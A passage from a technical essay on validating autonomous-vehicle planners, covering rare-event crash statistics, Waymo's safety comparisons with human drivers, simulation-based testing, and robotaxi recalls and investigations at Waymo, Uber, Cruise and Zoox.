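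The tests also used noise, fog, snow, changes in brightness and errors in the car's position. These make familiar scenes harder to see, and rescaling the network's signals may correct for that. An overturned lorry on a clear day is a different problem because it is easy to see but unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can become more confident without becoming more correct, and that small errors can accumulate over successive adjustments.

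### Shortcuts that raise no alarm

Detectors of unfamiliar scenes are weakest against shortcuts that work perfectly in the training data. Suppose our planner, trained where vans park mainly on one-way streets, encounters a parked van on a two-way street. Its training data contains thousands of vans, two-way streets and oncoming cars, but the combination is unusual. Five models trained on the same recordings may all have learned to pull out, in which case a detector that relies on disagreement between them would miss the problem. The gradient-based detector checks whether it can forecast the recent motion of nearby road users, and a parked van and a steadily oncoming car are both easy to forecast. Adaptation also has little to correct, because perception confidence is already high.

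Hiding or altering inputs before deployment is a more direct way to find such a shortcut, because it tests what the plan depends on instead of how strange the scene looks. CADET can also mask suspicious objects while the planner runs, but its rule for judging which objects are relevant also makes mistakes. In the van example, the planner disregards the oncoming car, and masking other objects would not correct that.

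## Statistics of rare events and crash records

Altering a planner's inputs can expose a shortcut but doesn't show how often that shortcut will injure someone. Crash records measure harm directly, but serious crashes are so rare that even a large fleet records only a few.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal event in every mile, independent of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

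(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of p per mile, a fleet's chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn is 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore make a record of n miles without a death less than 5% likely. By this *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n miles with no events is about 3/n.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive 3 / (1.10 per 100 million), or about 273 million miles, to show a lower rate. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles.

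A single death makes the requirement much longer.

| Deaths in n miles | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million |

These distances are also optimistic, because a good car can fail the test by bad luck. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would cause 2.4 deaths on average in 273 million miles, so it has only a 9% chance of causing none. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance, so the test barely distinguishes the two. An 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement requires roughly 13 billion miles. Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of causing two deaths or fewer in 572 million miles.

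This argument comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study. It calculated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, so the study concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before release. Commercial fleets have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but only after release, with members of the public in and around the cars.

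One reply is that developers already have some confidence in the car's safety before the driving starts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who worked on the same problem, describes estimating how much the driving adds to it. Suppose the car's true death rate is either a fifth of the human rate or twice the human rate. Driving 100 million miles without a death raises the probability of the lower rate to 98.5% if it was 90% on earlier evidence, and to 88% if it was only 50%. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence. For a learned planner, that confidence has to come from tests like those in the previous sections.

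### Why the long tail is harder than one rare event

The rule of three treats fatal events as one kind of event with a single rate. In practice, developers fix the failures they find while driving and then drive more, and how well this works depends on how many kinds of failure there are.

Two hypothetical fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles. Fleet A faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, while Fleet B faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion miles. Both fleets drive 10 million miles, and their engineers permanently fix each kind the first time it appears.

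Fleet A will have met every kind of surprise about 100 times and has nothing left to fix. Fleet B will have met about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, and fixed about 1% of the total. It will then meet a surprise every 10,100 miles. Halving its original rate of surprises would take almost 700 million miles. Fleet B's engineers also can't confirm a fix by driving, because under the rule of three, a kind that occurs once in a billion miles would need 3 billion miles without a recurrence.

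Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, made this argument in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He warned that with a heavy tail of surprises, as in Fleet B, simply repeating the cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the vehicle safe enough. A fleet's own records can help determine whether real traffic is more like Fleet A or Fleet B.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

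The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the surprises a fleet has met to estimate how many more kinds are still out there:

P(next surprise is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of surprises so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The estimate N₁/N works because a surprise removed from the log would look new to someone who had only the rest if no other surprise of its kind remained. There are N₁ such surprises, so N₁/N is the share that would have looked new.

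Suppose a fleet logs 200 surprises in 10 million miles. Sixty kinds appear once, 25 kinds appear twice, and 15 kinds appear six times each. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 60/200, or 30%, with a 95% range of very roughly 20–40%. If engineers fixed all 100 known kinds perfectly, the fleet would still meet a surprise about every 167,000 miles, compared with every 50,000 before. More driving would lower the rate of surprises further, but the fleet will find fewer new kinds in the next 10 million miles than in the last.

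The estimate depends on how situations are grouped into kinds. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Engineers have seen this kind thousands of times if they file the child under "pedestrian", but only once if they file the scene separately. In the numerical example, merging 40 of the one-off kinds into ten broader kinds would cut the estimate from 30% to 10% without changing anything on the road. Situations should be grouped by what the planner treats as similar, but nobody knows what that is when the planner may rely on shortcuts.

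The estimate is also based only on surprises recorded in the log. A planner that pulls out around parked vans without checking the opposite lane produces no surprise until a car comes the other way. The estimate applies only to the roads and software that produced the log, and it makes no distinction between harmless and fatal surprises.

Koopman expects remote assistance to provide much of the help with edge cases, if the industry takes seriously how well it works. The vehicle would still have to recognise that it needs help, and detectors of unfamiliar scenes are unreliable.

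### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash comparisons for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and fewer in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas.

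The crash counts in this table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's counts.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

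These differences are too large to be due to chance. A planner with a dangerous shortcut that often mattered in these cities would be very unlikely to produce such a record, unless another part of the system caught its mistakes.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at about half (88 compared with 169), so these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total.

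*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of each crash type in automated and human driving. The comparison needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it can't show whether any type has become more or less frequent.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

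### How the human benchmark works

Human drivers don't crash equally often everywhere, and robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts where crashes are common. Since October 2024, as the release notes from Waymo (2025) explain, the company has adjusted the benchmark for this. It divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there:

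benchmark = Σ_i w_i × h_i

h_i is the human crash rate in cell i, and w_i is the fraction of Waymo's miles in that cell. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving there, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1 is then a 79% reduction instead of 64%.

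The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on details that outsiders can't easily check. It also doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

Waymo also corrects for crashes that drivers never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. This correction raises the injury benchmark by nearly half. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers somewhat.

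A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the national rate of crashed vehicles. That rate is higher than the crash rate because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make any robotaxi fleet look much worse.

In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes but kept the requirement for those in which the self-driving car struck something. Waymo then dropped one outcome, all property-damage crashes, from its comparison with human drivers, because no crash data for human drivers follow the same reporting rule.

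### An independent check

Researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) instead read the crash narratives that companies had filed between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes that met it, in about 50 million miles.

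That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval of 0.25–0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11–0.32). These results support Waymo's main finding without relying on its location adjustment.

The results vary by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. The San Francisco result may understate the difference, since Waymo notes that California's police records leave out many minor crashes.

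The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. In Phoenix, the figures are 1.33 and 1.95, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole gap. The same correction would raise San Francisco's 1.27 only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects the difference in crash rates between the whole urban area and the dense districts where Waymo drives. Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either method, by 76% in the IIHS analysis and 90% in its own, but the narrow intervals understate the uncertainty about the size of this advantage.

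Nearly half of the Waymos in these 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain the whole reduction, because Waymo's cars also had far fewer airbag deployments, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also cites a study of insurance data covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars.

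Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that the cars in the comparison drive only on mapped city roads. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car drives as well as a careful person. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a reduction in overall harm as only a starting point. Overall harm could fall while the risk to one group, such as children near schools, rose.

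The comparison isn't possible for other companies, because they must report crashes but aren't required to report miles. Waymo discloses its miles voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current reporting system can't support continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

### Which severe outcomes have enough miles

Waymo now has enough miles across its cities to show a reduction in serious injuries and deaths combined. The evidence for individual cities is thinner. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had no such crashes there. Human drivers would have had about 10 in Los Angeles over the same miles, so zero is strong evidence of a reduction. They would have had between 3 and 4 in Austin, which is borderline under the rule of three. In Atlanta they would have had about 2, and a fleet no safer than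 human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

Deaths alone are harder to assess. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 273 million miles given by the rule of three, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately on its comparison page. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city robotaxis because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways.

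Teoh and colleagues provide a closer benchmark. On surface streets in the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with no more than one over that distance would have a rate significantly below the human one, but two would be slightly too many for a significant difference. If Waymo's true rate were 80% lower than the human rate, the difference would be significant only about two times in three. This is consistent with Waymo's judgement that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate finding on deaths.

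Freeways are a larger gap. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

### When the mix of roads changes

A fleet's average crash rate depends on where it drives as well as on how well it drives:

R = Σ_k w_k × r_k

r_k is the fleet's crash rate on road type k, and w_k is the share of miles on that type. Suppose a fleet is excellent on city streets but has a weakness on freeways that nobody has noticed. The invented figures below are serious crashes per 100 million miles.

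| | City streets | Freeways | Old mix (98% streets, 2% freeways) | New mix (60% streets, 40% freeways) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Human drivers | 20 | 5 | 19.7 | 14.0 |

On freeways, the fleet is twice as dangerous as human drivers. Under the old mix of driving, its overall serious crash rate is 94% lower than theirs. When the fleet moves 40% of its driving to freeways, its overall rate is still 67% lower than theirs but nearly four times what it was before. Anyone who used the old average to predict the new risk would underestimate it by that factor.

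The cumulative average takes longer to reflect the change. If the fleet drove 300 million miles under the old mix and then 50 million under the new one, its average over the whole record would be only about 1.7.

The old record would probably have included no serious freeway crashes to warn of the problem. Two percent of 300 million miles is 6 million freeway miles, over which the fleet would have 0.6 serious crashes on average and a 55% chance of none. Even with no serious crashes in 6 million miles, the upper bound on the rate is 50 per 100 million miles, ten times the human freeway rate. The record therefore can't establish that the fleet is safe on freeways, even if the overall crash rate is low.

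In this distribution shift, the planner stays the same and the inputs change. Adjusting the human benchmark for location doesn't solve the problem, because the fleet's own crash rate on the new roads is still unknown. Reporting each road type separately would at least show how little evidence there is for some of them. The same problem arises in a new city, in snow and in school zones. It can also arise within one road type, as with the construction zones that led to the halt in Waymo's freeway driving in 2026.

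### When the software changes

A software update doesn't change the mix of roads, but it can change every r_k. Waymo's comparison combines crashes from all releases because splitting them by release would leave too few in each group. The company argues that grouping versions is normal in vehicle-safety research, as in studies of emergency braking across several manufacturers. The combined record can be used to estimate how safe the technology has been so far, but it doesn't show that the newest release is as safe as earlier ones.

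Suppose an update raises the rate of serious crashes from 1 to 5 per 100 million miles. Over the next 20 million miles, the fleet would average one such crash, with a 37% chance of none. If it had exactly one, adding this period to Waymo's record would raise the pooled rate from 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At millions of miles a week, Waymo's cars would take weeks to drive that far, and by then another update may have replaced the faulty one.

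To count miles driven with old software as evidence for new software, a developer needs reason to believe that the update didn't make the relevant behaviour worse. Engineers may be able to trace the effects of a small change to a hand-written rule, but retraining a network can change its response to any scene. Even retraining on the same data changed which neighbouring road users helped Jost and colleagues' model make predictions. Two releases could therefore have similar average scores but rely on different cues.

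Waymo evaluates each candidate release against acceptance criteria that are separate from the crash comparison, and later uses the road record to check that approval process. Evidence that a new release is safe therefore comes mainly from tests before deployment, which have to include rare scenes without waiting for them to happen on the road.

### Mining recorded drives

A fleet's existing recordings are the simplest source of rare scenes. Engineers can search them for hard braking, requests for remote help, large disagreements between models, or images that match a description such as "animal on the road".

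Waymo's Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, released in 2025, contains about 4,000 clips of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. At a frequency of 0.03%, finding that many by random sampling would require about 13 million clips. People also rated alternative paths in the scenes, so a planner can score well without matching the recorded car's path.

These scenes are rare in a dataset, but a fleet encounters them often. If a clip lasts 20 seconds and the car averages 25 mph, a situation that appears in 0.03% of clips turns up about every 460 miles, whereas a death on American roads occurs about every 90 million miles. Mining gives developers real scenes with their sensor data, but it can find only what has already happened and what the search can recognise. None of the searches above would find the shortcut around parked vans if the opposite lane was always empty.

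A mined dataset by itself is also a poor measure of risk. A planner that fails in 10% of the clips could have almost any failure rate on the road, depending on how often each kind of situation occurs there.

### Generating dangerous scenes

Developers can instead alter recorded scenes or build new ones. At our junction, they might make the cyclist swing out half a second earlier, hide an oncoming car behind the van, or make the road wet. A search program can then focus on changes that bring the vehicle closer to a collision. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a tool called BreakPoint that searches for edge cases in this way and feeds the results into its risk estimates.

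A search can show that a failure is possible, which is useful for fixing it. Its hit rate isn't a crash rate, because the search deliberately looks for trouble. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. If x is a scene, C(x) is 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if not, and the test runs n scenes, the estimated crash probability is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ_i C(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

p(x) is how likely the scene is in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is how likely it is in the test. The ratio p/q reduces the weight of each crash by as much as the test exaggerated the scene.

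Suppose a lorry cuts in dangerously close in one of every 100,000 ordinary drives. The test makes this happen in half of the simulated drives, so each drive with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,000 simulated drives, about 500 include the cut-in, and the vehicle crashes in 20 of them. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 4 crashes per 10 million drives. It would take about 50 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic to produce 20 crashes.

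The method requires q to cover every scene in which the vehicle might crash. If the test never includes a cyclist swinging out, the estimate leaves out crashes with such cyclists. If the test includes them much less often than they occur in traffic, a single crash gets a very large weight and makes the estimate unstable.

Real driving makes this instability worse. The weight for a whole drive is the product of p/q over every action that several road users choose at hundreds of moments, so small differences can multiply into huge ones. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, addressed this by changing other drivers' behaviour only at critical moments, so that p and q are equal and the ratio is 1 at all others. They trained the simulated drivers to choose manoeuvres with reinforcement learning, and removed uneventful moments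 from the training so that it focused on the rare informative ones. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. They also used it on test tracks with a real automated car that reacted to simulated traffic.

### Whose model of the world

The main objection to all simulated testing is that p(x) comes from a model of traffic, which may be wrong. If lorries cut in once in 10,000 drives but the model assumes once in 100,000, the estimated risk from cut-ins will be ten times too low. Running more simulations reduces the statistical uncertainty in the estimate but does not correct this error.

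Scenes missing from the model are a worse problem, because p(x) is zero for them and they add nothing to the estimate. In the Good–Turing example, 30% of future surprises would be of kinds the fleet hadn't encountered. A simulator built from that fleet's log could model every known kind perfectly and still omit these. The formula speeds up the measurement of known risks, which is what Fleet A needs, but it does little for Fleet B.

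The simulated road users may also react unrealistically, as some did in Zhou and colleagues' simulator. Errors like that can make a safe planner look dangerous, while simulated drivers who always brake in time can hide a planner's dangerous behavior.

Developers can check a simulator's predictions of common events against the fleet's driving logs. If it predicts that the fleet will brake hard once every 500 miles and touch another vehicle once every 100,000 miles, they can test both rates within weeks. If the rates match, developers have some reason to trust the simulator on rarer events, though those may have different causes. For example, most minor contacts happen at low speed, while many fatal crashes happen at high speed.

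The check is least reliable when the traffic model and the planner learned from the same recordings. A simulator trained on recordings from the city where vans park on one-way streets will seldom place a parked van and an oncoming car on the same road. It will reproduce ordinary traffic very accurately and give a low crash rate for the planner that pulls out without checking for oncoming traffic. To expose the fault, someone has to think of adding the oncoming car or use recordings from a city where cars do approach parked vans from the other direction.

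## Recalls and investigations of deployed vehicles

Recalls and official investigations begin with a scene in which a vehicle has already failed on a public road, so nobody has to anticipate the scene. In the United States, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, so recalled vehicles rarely return to a workshop.

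A filing can show that a forecast was wrong without showing why. A learned shortcut can cause a wrong forecast in an unusual scene, but so can too few training examples, a badly designed hand-written rule or a perception error.

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

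According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the towed pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle towed this way. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, before filing the recall in February after several discussions with NHTSA.

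In most recordings, a towed vehicle follows the one towing it, and a moving vehicle travels roughly along its own length. A model that relied on either pattern as a shortcut would misjudge this pickup. But a hand-written formula for trailers could contain the same assumption, and Waymo listed the cause as "not reported". Engineers could replay the scene with the pickup straightened or the tow truck deleted, and check which change corrected the forecast. Waymo mentions no such test in the filing.

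The second collision matters because the rule of three assumes that crashes are independent. If one human driver misjudges a strange load, the next may well judge it correctly, but two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene. Their crashes therefore aren't independent, and a fault that has never appeared in millions of miles could cause several crashes in one afternoon.

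### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two earlier cases also involved wrong predictions, and in one of them investigators published how the software produced its forecasts.

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's outputs in its 2019 report. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Over the next few seconds, the software changed its classification of her several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

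Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It then predicted a path based on the new class. It treated an "other" object as stationary and often predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. None of these predictions put her in front of the car until it was too late to avoid her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for a second so that it would not react to false alarms.

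The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This assumption is very similar to the zebra-crossing rule that a network might learn from recordings, but here engineers built it in. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

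In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. According to Cruise, the car had detected both sections of the bus before the rear section blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the bus's motion from the hidden front section, and the car braked too late when the rear section slowed. Cruise updated its software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

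The bus and the towed pickup each involved two connected bodies, and a prediction system can misjudge how such bodies will move if it assumes too simple a link between them. Cruise explained more than Waymo did by identifying which information the forecast used. But its explanation doesn't show whether a network had learned to rely on the bus's front section or engineers had written a rule to do so.

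### How an update led Waymos to pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

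Good Morning America reported that cameras on school buses in Austin recorded violations by Waymo vehicles. The school district documented 19 in the autumn term. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains in unusual detail why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for school buses. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that a Waymo waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus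 or another priority vehicle, and the older feature made the car move off.

This is strong evidence that a change to prediction caused a new failure, because the behaviour appeared with the release and Waymo traced how the change led to it. It also shows how an update can make a feature unsafe without changing the feature itself. It isn't evidence of a shortcut, because Waymo doesn't disclose whether the change involved a retrained network or why the new method got these encounters wrong.

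Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. The Austin district's count is higher because the district included every violation recorded since August, including any from before the September release, while Waymo included only citations it attributed to this fault. CBT News reported that, according to the district, the violations included five in November and one on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its fleet.

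### Why the violations continued after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's opening document, notes that the agency keeps the total confidential and that a query isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

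The incidents after the update show that cars with the fix still passed stopped buses, but the fix could have prevented many violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was on most cars for about eight school weeks before Waymo finished the update, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the update and the query. If there was one violation a week before the fix and the fix prevented three quarters of them, there would be eight violations before it and almost nine after it, assuming that NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query. Growth in the fleet would increase the later number.

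One possible reason is that the recall covered a narrower problem than the one NHTSA was investigating. Waymo reported a defect in which cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus moved off too early. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers any case of passing a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing, or that had its stop arm out. A car that never recognised the bus would fall under NHTSA's request but not under the defect Waymo reported. Waymo also found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing stopped buses, which suggests that some cars had passed buses for other reasons before the September release.

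Testing a repair on the known examples would not reveal those other reasons. Suppose engineers replay the 12 cited encounters with the new software. If the software still fails at one bus in 1,000, it has a 99% chance of waiting correctly in all 12. A fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses a week would then commit about five violations in that time.

The 12 encounters are also likely to resemble each other, and engineers who used them to design the repair can't treat them as an independent test. A better test would vary the direction of approach, the position of the stop arm, what the car can see of the bus, and which vehicles are waiting behind, with some combinations withheld from those engineers until the final check. They would also need to confirm that the car still makes way for an ambulance, since the repair weakens a feature meant to help it do so. Waymo reports "successful validation"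 of its fix but doesn't describe the tests, which may have gone well beyond replays.

### Entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones led to two recalls in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report details of the autumn events from the later filing.

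| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | One car, then five, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them from 16 to 29 June |
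| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cases of cars entering closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

The two filings list 13 and 11 events. The true total may be higher, because Waymo also mentions unspecified "other events" in the first filing. According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, one press report put the number of vehicles in the November recalls at 3,871, but that is the number from June.

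The number of vehicles in a recall depends on the size of the fleet, not on how many cars misbehaved. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 vehicles in early 2024 to 1,212 in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and 4,488 by November 2026, largely because the company was running more cars.

In the June filing, Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. More varied training examples or better perception may be needed if a car doesn't recognise the zone. A car that recognises the cones but steers between them to avoid something else has a planning problem, which better recognition alone won't solve. It is unclear from the wording how many of the seven cars had each fault. Waymo's remedy addressed both and also made cars slow down when they detect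 that they may be in a construction zone.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. Closures may vary so much that each repair covers only some of them, as with the many rare kinds of surprise that Fleet B faced in the earlier example. Or a single underlying fault may have remained after all the repairs. The lists of events are consistent with both explanations. They are also consistent with a large drop in the rate at which cars entered closed lanes, because the number of closures the cars handled correctly is unknown.

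California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, without waiting for an explanation. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because crews were present in the construction zones. In another incident shortly before the ban, police were slowing all traffic behind a patrol car when a Waymo tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. Waymo's nationwide suspension followed about a week later, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*.

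Waymo says the November closed-lane recall concerns unusual circumstances and that the events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company was still working on a remedy when it filed. It calls the recalls standard steps in its safety process and cites its low rate of injury crashes compared with human drivers.

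As the previous section showed, that record contains too few freeway miles to settle this question. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. If the 11 entries in the November filing were independent and each carried a 24% risk of collision, there would still be a 5% chance of no collisions.

### Police hand signals and flooded roads

Waymo filed its other November recall on the same day, the 19th. It concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November. According to Rivers, this recall also appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles.

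The software may have stopped applying the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. That would be nearly the reverse of the Cruise failure, in which the software kept relying on part of a bus it could no longer see. The published account doesn't confirm this explanation, or establish whether the mistake was in recognising the signal, retaining it or predicting other drivers' behaviour.

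An earlier recall is more specific about where the failure occurred. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The perception system detected the hazard, but the car's response was too weak. Alpamayo-1.5 had a similar problem with obstacles. Cercola and colleagues could examine that model's internals, but outsiders have only Waymo's one-sentence description of the flood problem.

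### Cases at other companies

The closest parallel to the towed pickup is a collision involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In April 2025, an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas was approaching a car that was slowly entering the road from the side. The software predicted that the other car would keep moving, but that car stopped and the two collided. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles the following month and named inaccurate prediction as the defect. A car entering from the side is far more ordinary than a pickup towed backwards, so a lack of similar recordings is a less obvious explanation. The recall doesn't establish which cue misled the software.

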